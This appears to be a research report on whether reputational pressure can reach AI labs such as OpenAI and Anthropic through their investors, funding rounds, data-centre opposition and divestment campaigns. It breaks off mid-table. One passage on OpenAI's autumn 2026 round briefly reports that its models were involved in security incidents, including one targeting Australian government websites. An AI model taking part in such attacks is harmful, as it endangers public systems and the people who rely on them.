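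If Amazon abandoned Anthropic because the public disliked the lab, it would have to sell a very large stake, perhaps at a low price, and would damage its relationship with one of its biggest customers. Bad press does not reduce what Anthropic owes Amazon, so Amazon has more reason to worry about anything that could stop Anthropic from paying, such as a collapse in sales or a law that keeps its models off the market.

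The terms of the investors' later payments reflect these concerns. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, and Amazon will release $15 billion in three equal parts as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. A boycott could cost Anthropic some of Google's money, but only if it made the company miss a revenue target. Anthropic has kept those targets secret, so outsiders can't tell how large a boycott would have to be to do that.

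### Amazon's conditions for OpenAI

Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It had to pay $15 billion on 31 March, subject to ordinary closing conditions, and the other $35 billion if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. Amazon could choose to pay some or all of the $35 billion earlier. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

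Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract for the $35 billion, gives more detail. Amazon could refuse to pay in any of these situations:

- OpenAI had broken an important promise in the agreement, or its statements about itself had turned out to be seriously wrong.
- Regulators had not approved the purchase, or a law or court order prohibited it.
- OpenAI had agreed to sell itself, or was in bankruptcy proceedings.
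- OpenAI had failed to meet conditions relating to the two companies' commercial agreements.
- A "Specified Event" stood in the way.

Amazon's commitment to invest would also end immediately if AWS or OpenAI validly terminated their collaboration agreement, so the investment depended on the business relationship continuing.

None of the published conditions mentions public opinion, safety or ethics. But Amazon blacked out the definition of a Specified Event, the commercial conditions and the milestones. A Specified Event could be a scandal, but it could equally be a regulatory problem. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a pre-signing report that one trigger might be OpenAI reaching AGI. The published contract neither confirms this nor rules it out.

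Amazon ended up paying the full $50 billion within five months. It invested $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, PYMNTS reports. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid.

The size of the second payment suggests that Amazon chose to make it. Under the contract, a milestone or a listing would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, but in the second quarter it bought only some of them. A regulatory limit could have split the purchase, and a redacted clause might allow for other exceptions. Still, Amazon probably put at least $13.7 billion into OpenAI voluntarily in the months after QuitGPT began.

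Amazon also had a financial reason to pay. The contract fixed the share price in February at a level that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including all the new money. Buyers on the secondary market valued the company at $933 billion in July, so at that price Amazon's last $21.3 billion bought shares worth about $23.3 billion. Even an investor that disliked OpenAI's work for the Pentagon would have given up a paper gain of about $2 billion by refusing to pay.

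### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A former director later said the board had aimed to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The board controlled the whole organisation, including the for-profit company that investors had funded. It had no duty to make money for those investors, and they had no formal power over the decision.

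Microsoft had other ways to influence OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes how Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees and played a central part in negotiating Altman's return. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing, and Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

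Thrive Capital and other venture investors also wanted Altman back, and they had influence over the staff's money. Employees could rarely sell their shares, but they had been expecting Thrive to buy some. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of deals to buy staff shares and considered valuing their own holdings at zero.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Altman was reinstated five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

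The sale to Thrive closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier price could sell them for about $2.8 million, ignoring any dilution from new shares. If OpenAI had collapsed, the shares might have been worth nothing.

This doesn't show that money decided the outcome. The board gave little explanation for the dismissal, so employees could have signed out of loyalty to Altman or fear for the company's work. The Harvard chapter says it can only speculate. But the main investors and almost all the staff wanted the same thing, and between them they controlled the computing, the labour and the demand for OpenAI's shares. The board depended on all three, and it gave in within a week.

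Microsoft's shares also fell when news of the crisis broke. Microsoft responded by defending OpenAI's commercial leadership against directors who said they were protecting its mission. Trouble at a lab can therefore make a listed investor act, but not necessarily in the way the lab's critics want. The crisis threatened the loss of a whole research team, which the earlier model treats as the most dangerous kind of trouble. Microsoft's reaction is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if a lab were merely unpopular.

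### Staff and partners who share in the profits

The Harvard chapter builds a general argument on this episode. It starts from work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described how listed companies tend to abandon their social aims. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution accept the higher price. The board therefore increases pollution itself to keep bidders away. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift".

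OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist pressure from shareholders. OpenAI gave control to a nonprofit and capped what investors could earn. At Anthropic, an independent trust elects a majority of the board. The chapter argues that the labs needed protection from a different group, which it calls "superstakeholders": staff and suppliers who have large claims on future profits and could also cripple the lab by leaving. Both labs created this group by paying partly in shares for scarce researchers and computing that they could not afford to buy entirely with cash.

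An ordinary employee or supplier usually prefers a safe company, because it will still be there to pay them next year. If they also own shares, a large possible gain can make up for the risk of failure. According to the chapter, superstakeholders therefore push a lab towards profitable but riskier choices, and they have far more leverage than a normal shareholder.

At Anthropic, little of this leverage comes from votes. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders was to hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the listing. Strategic partners mainly hold shares with almost no voting rights, and Mint notes that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Amazon's influence therefore has to come from its money and computers, as Microsoft's did in 2023.

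Other critics of the labs go further, arguing that a frontier lab needs more money and computing power than anyone but profit-seeking companies will supply, and that such a company won't keep paying for models the lab may decide not to release. It could fund a rival instead, and the lab's researchers would move there for the computing power. On this view, even a safety-minded lab has to maximize profit to stay at the frontier. Investors can attach demands of this kind to their money. Part of SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI, for example, depended on the lab changing its corporate structure.

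But labs have more freedom than this argument suggests. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had paused AI training for a month, even though any pause gives rivals time to catch up. Labs also depend less on any single supplier than they once did. Microsoft was essential to OpenAI in 2023, whereas Anthropic now buys from three competing cloud companies. If one threatened to withdraw, the others might welcome the business, though moving that much work would take time.

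The theory of superstakeholders also fits the events of 2026 less well. Staff with valuable shares were among those who criticized OpenAI's first agreement with the Pentagon, so owning shares doesn't always make people put profit first. Many of the labs' suppliers are also now creditors as well as shareholders. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's notes and expects at least $110 billion in payments for computing, which gives it a strong interest in Anthropic surviving until 2036. By the chapter's reasoning, that should make Amazon more cautious about large risks, but it gives Amazon no similar reason to care about embarrassment.

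### Anthropic's investors during the Pentagon dispute

The February 2026 dispute was a harder test of these investors than a consumer boycott, because it set Anthropic against the government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the American military and earn fees from reselling Claude, so they had something to lose whether they supported Anthropic or distanced themselves from it.

Amazon signed its $50 billion agreement with OpenAI on the day Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the financing had been in preparation for months. Amazon also kept working with Anthropic, and in April the two companies struck a new deal in which Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", according to Hindustan Times. Broadcom's $42 billion agreement took effect on 31 March, little more than a month after the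 dispute became public.

These deals are good evidence that two of Anthropic's most important suppliers were still willing to tie their business to it during its open conflict with the government. They don't show what investors asked for in private. A company that resells Claude to defence contractors could have urged Anthropic to settle, or lobbied the government on its behalf, and the contracts would look the same.

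Unlike most scandals, the dispute also made Anthropic more popular with consumers, so investors who stayed were tolerating official hostility rather than public disgust. Their loyalty is more impressive in one way, because the government could do Anthropic far more damage than a boycott could. But it doesn't show how they would react if customers and officials turned against a lab at the same time.

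### Whether criticism can reach a lab through its investors

Most strategic investors are listed companies, and several sell to the public. Amazon looks the most exposed, because it is a retailer with a large stake in Anthropic. Axios' *Amazon revenue soars as AI investments pay off* (2026) attributed $53.4 billion of Amazon's $62.6 billion profit in the second quarter of 2026 to pre-tax gains, mainly from Anthropic. Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר* (2026), an Israeli newspaper report, valued the stake at about $190 billion at the end of June.

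Even so, only a small part of any damage to Anthropic would reach Amazon's share price. If a scandal cut the value of its stake by 10%, Amazon would lose $19 billion on paper, about 0.7% of its market value of roughly $2.8 trillion. By comparison, Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published its third-quarter results in October. D'Innocenzio reported that investors were concerned about Amazon's core operations and the cash it was spending on AI. Its free cash flow over the previous 12 months had been minus $42.4 billion.

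Shareholders like these could restrain a lab for reasons unrelated to its reputation. If they make Amazon spend less on data centres, Anthropic and OpenAI may get less computing power. Public opposition to data centres could add to that pressure by raising Amazon's costs, but the shareholders would still be objecting to the expense.

A boycott of Amazon's shops over its ties to a lab would also have to be very large to outweigh the value of those ties. Amazon's North American and international divisions, which include its shops, had third-quarter sales of $156 billion and an operating margin of about 6.6%. If a boycott removed 1% of those sales for three months, Amazon would lose roughly $100 million in profit at that average margin. It would be very unlikely to give up a $190 billion holding to avoid that loss.

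Cutting ties with Anthropic is the most expensive thing critics could ask of Amazon, though. It would cost Amazon almost nothing to ask Anthropic's managers to explain themselves or to change one product. Under the cost model, even mild criticism could prompt Amazon's chief executive to call Anthropic's, and the public might never hear about it.

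## How the need for new money exposes a lab

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank have business reasons to keep the OpenAI shares they own. But OpenAI also needs somebody to buy new ones, and an investor who would never sell because of a scandal can still decline to put in more money. The claim that this exposes a lab to reputational pressure has four premises:

1. The lab spends more than it earns.
2. It therefore has to go back to investors often.
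3. Those investors care about the lab's reputation, or about what a bad reputation can lead to, such as lawsuits and new laws.
4. If they refused, the lab would suffer enough to change its conduct.

OpenAI's own forecasts support the first two premises. The evidence for the other two is much weaker.

### How long OpenAI's money lasts

OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, which summarizes a company presentation seen by the Financial Times. The company forecasts $840 billion of revenue over those years and $856 billion of spending on computing power and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* puts its other spending at $262 billion, which accounts for the rest of the burn. In May the company had expected to burn $305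 billion. Both forecasts are optimistic about revenue. The newer one has it growing almost tenfold, from $36 billion to $350 billion a year.

OpenAI has already promised much of this spending to suppliers. In July, it had more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Some of these commitments are non-binding (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*), so OpenAI could probably cut spending if money ran short. It would then have less computing power than it planned and might fall behind its rivals.

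If OpenAI burned the $278 billion evenly over 60 months, or about $4.6 billion a month, the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 would last about 26 months, until mid-2028. This agrees with the Financial Times' report that the money will run out by 2028. If a new round takes six months to arrange, OpenAI would have to start by about the end of 2027.

| Money | Months of average burn |
|---|---|
| $122 billion (raised in March 2026) | 26 |
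| $30 billion (first sought in September) | 6.5 |
| $20 billion (the later target) | 4.3 |
| $11 billion (received by 6 November) | 2.4 |

In fact OpenAI went back to investors in September 2026, less than six months after the March round closed. The calculation gives only the latest date at which a lab can start raising money, and a lab that waited until then would have to accept almost any terms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (amount in Singapore dollars) mentions that OpenAI could also use the money to delay its stock-market listing by another quarter or two and to buy more companies.

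OpenAI must find about $156 billion by 2030, on top of what it raised in March. Unless it goes public or borrows, that would take more than five funding rounds of $30 billion each.

QuitGPT saw it as a weakness that OpenAI was "losing three times more than they earn", as quoted in Common Dreams. But at that rate OpenAI spends $4 for every $1 it earns, so its customers supply only a quarter of the money it spends. If a boycott cut its revenue by 10%, it would have to find another 2.5% of its spending elsewhere.

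The ratio of losses to revenue had also improved by the autumn. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, gives third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, plus $2.6 billion of pay in shares. With that pay included, the loss was 1.35 times revenue. Even if QuitGPT had cost OpenAI $50 million a month, the most the campaign's own claims could support, the March money would have run out only about nine days sooner. The campaign would have needed to change investors' minds as well to endanger OpenAI.

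### SoftBank's deadline in 2025

Critics of OpenAI benefited from its need for money in 2025, but through officials rather than investors. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control of OpenAI in return for shares. The following spring, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. Most of the money would come at the end of 2025, and SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by then.

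OpenAI could not meet this deadline on its own. Its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, oversee how charities use their assets. Either could have asked a court to block the plan. Even if OpenAI eventually won, the lawsuit could have lasted past 31 December and put $20 billion at risk.

Civil-society groups focused on the two attorneys general. A coalition of Californian foundations, charities and labour groups pressed Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter asking both officials to stop the restructuring. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two officials' staff.

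In August the parents of a Californian teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his death. Jennings and Bonta wrote to the company in early September about this and other deaths, and asked about its safety precautions as part of their inquiry into the restructuring. OpenAI could not simply wait for the scandal to pass, as companies often can, because it needed these officials to allow the restructuring before the end of the year.

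On 28 October they let the restructuring go ahead. In return they obtained several commitments:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI tells the attorneys general about major changes to its governance in advance, and stays in California.

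The critics did not get everything they wanted. The new structure removed the cap on investors' returns, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, making the nonprofit less likely to overrule it. SoftBank evidently found the terms acceptable, since it paid the rest of its money in December. By November 2026 it had provided about $65 billion in total, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

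It is hard to say how much the deadline contributed. The attorneys general would have had the same legal powers without it, and OpenAI made its largest concession almost eight months before it. Neither official has publicly mentioned using SoftBank's money as a threat. Still, with $20 billion at stake, OpenAI had a strong reason to settle quickly.

SoftBank wanted OpenAI to become a more conventional company, while the critics wanted to preserve the nonprofit's power. SoftBank's condition helped the critics only because OpenAI needed permission to meet it from officials who were listening to them. If SoftBank had attached no conditions, or only conditions that OpenAI could meet alone, OpenAI's need for money might not have helped the critics at all.

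### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

OpenAI began its next funding round amid alarming news about its models. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* that they had been involved in several security incidents, one of which targeted Australian government websites. OpenAI had announced pauses in training its newest models in August and September. In the last week of September, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its internal safety standards.

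The valuation OpenAI was discussing with investors rose from about $1.2 trillion in mid-September to $1.4 trillion at the end of the month, when it should have fallen if investors punished a lab for such news. One person familiar with the talks said that investors were leading the demand. A likely reason is the 70% rise in run-rate revenue since July, which appears in the same report. But $1.4 trillion was what OpenAI asked for, and nobody had agreed to pay it.

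| Date in 2026 | Money | Pre-money valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Early talks | More than $1.2 trillion |
| End of September | At least $30 billion sought | About $1.4 trillion |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | $11 billion received, up to $20 billion expected | $1.25 trillion |
| 12 November | $15 billion raised, according to CNBC | $1.25 trillion |
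| 1 December | Still short of $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

The valuation and the size of the funding round fell at different times, and probably for somewhat different reasons. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reported that OpenAI lowered the valuation about 12 days before the midterm elections, after some investors objected to it. *A ressaca eleitoral que ameaça os planos bilionários da OpenAI*, in the Brazilian news magazine Veja, reasonably concludes that the vote cannot explain the whole change.

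Investors had financial reasons to hesitate by then. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Technology shares were also falling. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq closed on 5 November almost 12% below its 6 October record. It lost 5.5% that day, so it was already down about 7%.

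OpenAI was still seeking up to $30 billion in late October, but the expected total dropped to $20 billion around the election. NDTV, carrying a Bloomberg report, attributes investors' worse mood to spending on AI infrastructure and possible new obstacles to data centres after the vote. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, rejected suggestions that the company had scaled back its plans.

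By December investors were complaining to the Financial Times that OpenAI's accounts were opaque and that it was burning cash too fast. Some were irritated that it had presented the lower price as a benefit to them. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that one financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Faisal also says that only about $11 billion was secure, which conflicts with CNBC's earlier figure of $15 billion. The higher figure may include promises that investors had not yet carried out.

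None of these accounts gives the security incidents or the shelved model as a reason for refusing. They may still have played a part, since such incidents may be one reason an investor fears new regulation. But investors bought more than $80 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, even though Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that AI might endanger humanity. Investors seem to have judged the two labs mainly on their finances.

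Safety may have mattered indirectly. OpenAI sought this money as a bridge because it had postponed its listing, and Altman said he wanted to get through a period of heightened concern about AI safety before going public. If that was the real reason, OpenAI turned to private investors because of its safety problems, just before AI shares fell. But Tom's Hardware notes that some experts suspected OpenAI delayed because it was unsure how the stock market would value a company with such large losses.

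### How anger about data centres reaches investors

Public hostility to data centres had a clearer financial effect. Residents objected to the centres' use of water and electricity, and politicians promised restrictions. Investors then expected construction to become slower and more expensive, which would reduce chip companies' sales and AI companies' income.

Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centres in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters' view of data centres*. Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to stop approving data centres until the state passed protections for residents. Veja cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states where the results may bring new restrictions hold about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Texas alone has about a quarter.

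Share prices fell within two days, with Nvidia down 9% and AMD 17% on 5 November. The Irish Times' *US stocks drop sharply as Democrats win raises fears about AI investment* (2026), a Financial Times report, quotes a bank's investment chief as saying that investors feared AI spending had already peaked. KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) likewise connects the fall to voters' revolt against data centres. Doubts about the industry's spending also contributed. Shares recovered some of the loss the next day, when AMD regained 11% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, according to Mint.

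Higher building costs could hurt OpenAI far more than a consumer boycott. If local opposition raised its $856 billion computing bill by 5%, or about $43 billion, its expected burn to 2030 would rise from $278 billion to $321 billion. The money it raised in March would run out three or four months sooner. The QuitGPT boycott, even on its most generous count, would have cost OpenAI $3 billion over the same five years.

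The effect might begin slowly, however. Oracle and other partners own much of OpenAI's data-centre capacity, so they would bear the higher costs first and might pass them on later. Restrictions could also reduce OpenAI's cash burn at first, because it does not have to pay for data centres that are never built, and then hurt it through weaker models and lost sales. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, expected that about 10% of the 800 to 1,000 data centres planned in the United States would never go ahead, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers*.

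Only part of this counts as reputational pressure. Many residents wanted to protect their water and their electricity bills. A town's ban on data centres has legal force regardless of what anyone thinks of OpenAI. The ban also applies to every company, so even a lab that behaved perfectly would lose the site. This gives each lab little reason to behave better than its rivals, though all of them have reason to improve the industry's image.

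But dislike of AI seems to have strengthened the opposition. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to new data centres, he mentioned the environment, but also lost jobs and a threat to humanity's future. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wanted a "full-on pause" in the development of frontier models because safety was lagging. Altman said data centres were easy to point to because they were a physical form of "this broader thing".

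Nobody has measured how much each motive contributed. Singh's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble* reports a CNBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres an important or major issue. The question combined the two subjects, so voters worried about dangerous AI and voters worried about their electricity bills would have given the same answer.

OpenAI made concessions to this opposition. In January 2026 it promised that its Stargate data centres would not raise electricity prices for nearby residents, according to Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers' energy prices* (2026). Two days after the election it published a National Community Compact. According to Gil's *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*, OpenAI committed to limit its use of non-disclosure agreements with public officials, tell residents more about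 its building plans and noise, adapt its water use to each community, and pay for the electricity and energy infrastructure of future data centres that it owns and operates.

Those last words matter because partners own much of the capacity OpenAI uses. Unless OpenAI gets them to accept similar terms, the promise about electricity may not cover many sites.

The timing suggests that investor pressure didn't cause the compact, since OpenAI had been working on it since August, before the funding round began. Local opposition directly threatened OpenAI's building plans, and that was probably reason enough. The terms also match the residents' complaints and contain nothing about the safety of AI models. On election night Altman wrote that people's control over the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress", but he made no specific commitment with it. Three days later Friar said that OpenAI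 would keep expanding.

### A lower price is a mild penalty

When a lab sells new shares, its existing owners end up with a smaller fraction of the company. If *P* is the pre-money valuation and *I* is the new investment, the new investors receive

*I* / (*P* + *I*)

of the company. The table shows what OpenAI would give up to raise $30 billion at different prices.

| Pre-money valuation | Share of OpenAI sold for $30 billion |
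|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 2.1% |
| $1.25 trillion | 2.3% |
| $852 billion | 3.4% |
| $500 billion | 5.7% |

Raising $30 billion at a price of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion would have cost the existing owners about a quarter of a percentage point of the company, worth roughly $3 billion. Alternatively, the company could have sold only the original 2.1% and raised almost $27 billion. Managers would be unlikely to abandon an important plan to avoid either loss. The lower price was still 47% above the one investors had paid in March, so existing shareholders had still gained, though less than they hoped.

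A price below March's $852 billion could be more harmful. Staff who received shares at the March price would have lost money, and researchers choosing between labs might take that as a sign that OpenAI was losing to its rivals. TechCentral.ie reports that some analysts thought OpenAI might need to accept a price below $1.25 trillion unless markets improved, but $1.25 trillion is still about $400 billion above the March price.

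The shortfall in OpenAI's funding matters more than the price. A $20 billion round provides $10 billion less than OpenAI first wanted, which is about two months of spending at its average burn rate. Had the round ended at $11 billion, the shortfall would have been four months of spending. OpenAI could borrow some of the difference, but cheap loans are hard to get without an official credit rating, which it lacks.

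A company with enough cash to last into 2028 can bear even this, so one disappointing round is more a warning than a punishment. The fourth premise would be much stronger if investors kept refusing through 2027, when OpenAI plans to list, because OpenAI would then have to cut its computing plans or find tens of billions of dollars elsewhere.

### What anxious investors ask for

Investors who worry about a lab may push it in a direction its critics dislike. In the autumn round they asked for clearer accounts, slower spending and evidence of growth. None of the reports describes an investor asking for more safety testing or an outside audit.

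OpenAI answered by emphasizing growth. It said that annualised revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter, that its business customers had doubled, and that yearly revenue would triple to $105 billion in 2027. On 29 September, the day Altman explained that safety concerns had delayed the listing, the company launched an always-on AI agent called Dots. Around the same time, it introduced a $500 subscription and reduced some usage limits on its $200 plan. All of this was what an investor worried about cash burn would want to see, although OpenAI might have done it without a funding round because it was competing with Anthropic for business customers.

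Investors who demand that the lab burn less cash could please some of its critics by accident. If OpenAI bought less computing power, it would probably develop new models more slowly, as campaigners for a pause would like. However, it could also save money by testing models for less time or employing fewer safety researchers. Investors who care only about how much the lab saves have no reason to prefer one kind of saving to the other.

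Altman seems to expect private investors to tolerate caution better than the stock market would. He said OpenAI wanted to make some of its coming decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company" and that he believed investors would be patient about the listing. He had reason to flatter investors, since he was trying to raise money from them. But OpenAI shelved a model in the same week that news of the $30 billion target came out, which suggests its managers did not think investors would abandon it over one cancelled release.

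How cautious a lab can be depends on how much cash it has. Suppose OpenAI delayed a finished model by three months for extra safety tests. At its average rate, it would burn about $14 billion in that time without earning anything from the new model. It could wait if it had two years of cash, but with only six months of cash it might have to release the model early to convince investors that revenue was still growing.

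A lab that is short of money may agree more quickly to demands that cost little, such as ending secrecy agreements with local officials, and more slowly to expensive ones. OpenAI expected its cash to last until 2028 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision is a poor guide to what it would do if it were about to run out of money.

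## Whether campaigners can use investors as a lever

OpenAI's investors hesitated in autumn 2026 because of its finances. Campaigners could try to give investors other reasons to refuse funding by pressing the pension funds, banks and companies that fund AI labs. They can ask these investors to sell their shares (divestment) or to stop supplying new money. Divestment seldom costs a company much. Withholding new money has hurt coal companies, but the conditions that made this possible only partly hold for AI labs.

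### Why selling shares changes little

When a pension fund sells its shares in a lab, another investor buys them and the lab has as much cash as before. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two ways such a sale could still affect a company. The new owners could press managers to behave better, but this is unlikely if the old owners sold because they cared more than most investors about the company's conduct. Or the sale could lower the share price and so raise the company's cost of capital, which is the yearly return investors demand for supplying money. The company would then have to give up its less profitable projects.

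In a presentation of the research, Berk and van Binsbergen approximate the rise in the cost of capital with a short formula (the letters here are simplified):

increase = *M* × *D* × *g* / (1 − *g*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

- *M* is the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, about 6%.
- *D* is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's value, 27% in the main estimate. When it is larger, the remaining investors have more shares to absorb.
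- *g* is the fraction of invested money whose owners refuse to hold these companies, about 2%. Dividing it by 1 − *g* compares the money that has left with the money that remains.
- *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of targeted and other shares, 0.93. Two groups of shares that move this closely together are good substitutes, so investors need only a slightly lower price to swap one for the other.

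The result is 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), so a company whose investors wanted 10% a year would now have to offer them about 10.004%. The highest estimate Berk and van Binsbergen found is that a third of all invested money takes part, and even that would raise the required return by only about 0.1 percentage points. They calculate that more than 80% of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect. They also checked share prices when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible firms. Prices rose by 0.24% when companies joined, which was not statistically different from zero.

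A single AI lab makes up much less than 27% of the market, but its shares are more volatile, and the full formula multiplies the result by the square of their volatility relative to the market's. Suppose a lab makes up 2% of the market, has a correlation of 0.5 with other shares and is three times as volatile as the market. If investors with 2% of all invested money refuse to hold its shares, the lab's cost of capital rises by about 1.7 basis points. For a lab whose profits are on average 20 years away, this lowers the share price by about 0.3%, which few people would notice in a share as volatile as Anthropic's.

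The formula leaves out publicity. If press coverage influences managers directly, as King concluded, a divestment campaign that gets enough coverage might succeed even if the share price barely moves. The formula also assumes that anyone can buy the shares, which isn't true of a private funding round.

### When banks stopped financing coal

Companies that depend on bank loans may find it harder to replace their backers, because a new bank first has to learn about the business. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studied what happened when banks restricted coal financing under pressure from activists, investors and regulators. It identified 82 banks that released coal policies between 2014 and 2021. Banks with such policies had previously provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt.

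The study measured the effect in three steps:

1. It scored each bank's policy from 0 to 1, according to how many kinds of coal financing it banned. The Japanese bank MUFG, which ruled out only new coal power plants and one type of mining, scored 0.14. Barclays scored 0.93.
2. It calculated each coal company's exposure from the banks the company had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. A company that had raised half its debt through a bank scoring 0.8 and the rest through banks without a policy would have an exposure of 0.4.
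3. It compared companies of similar size in the same country to see whether the more exposed ones borrowed less. This reduces the risk of blaming the banks for a fall in borrowing that came from national laws or weak local demand for coal.

An increase in exposure of one standard deviation reduced a company's annual borrowing by about 20%. Green and Vallee found no sign that exposed companies sold more shares instead or formed new relationships with banks that had no coal policy. After 2015, the same increase in exposure made a coal plant 41% more likely to close in a given year.

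The 20% figure may overstate how much money companies lost, because the calculation behind it is very sensitive to years in which a company borrowed nothing. The chance that a company borrowed at all in a given year fell by only 5.6% of its usual level, and companies that did borrow didn't raise significantly less. The estimate of avoided emissions also fell from one gigaton in the working paper to 0.62 gigatons in the journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*. Still, the plant closures suggest that the banks' withdrawal did more than inconvenience the companies.

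In 2020 Kevin Ball, Whitehaven Coal's finance chief, said the company was "really well supported" by its banks. But in 2023 he said coal producers were finding it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding.

Pressure on banks has failed elsewhere. In an earlier campaign, activists persuaded banks to adopt policies against mountaintop removal, a kind of mining that blasts away summits to reach coal. A study cited by Green and Vallee found no evidence that these banks lent less to the targeted companies. In Operation Choke Point, the US Justice Department pressed a small number of banks to drop certain borrowers, who fully replaced the lost loans by borrowing from other lenders.

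### How far labs resemble coal companies

OpenAI needs outside money at least as badly as a coal company does. Few investors can lead a round of tens of billions of dollars, as OpenAI's reliance on three companies in March 2026 showed. In a market this small, the *g* in the formula should be the share of money that refuses among investors who could take part. If half of that money refuses, *g* / (1 − *g*) equals 1, about 50 times its value when 2% refuses.

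But coal was a small part of the typical bank's lending, so the banks had little to lose by leaving it, whereas Amazon would have to give up a huge stake to leave Anthropic. Under the cost model, campaigners should find it much easier to persuade a bank or pension fund with a small stake than a strategic investor with a large one, but a lab can also replace the small investor much more easily.

If some investors withdrew, state-backed Gulf investors, chip companies and wealthy individuals might replace them. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because plenty of other investors will fund it. OpenAI's trouble filling a $20 billion round suggests that fewer replacements are available at this scale, though it might have found more buyers at a lower price.

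Campaigners might get closer to the coal result by approaching the lenders that finance data centres. Green and Vallee expect their findings to apply to other capital-intensive industries that borrow through banks. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said debt was paying for a substantial part of the AI build-out, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. A lender that withdrew could delay a site. But as with coal, the campaign would still need most of the suitable lenders to refuse. A data centre that one lab can't use may also be just as useful to another.

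### A $20 billion round loses a backer

Suppose a lab that burns $4.6 billion a month wants to raise $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion. One investor has promised $8 billion but withdraws after a campaign.

| What happens next | Money raised | Effect on the lab |
|---|---|---|
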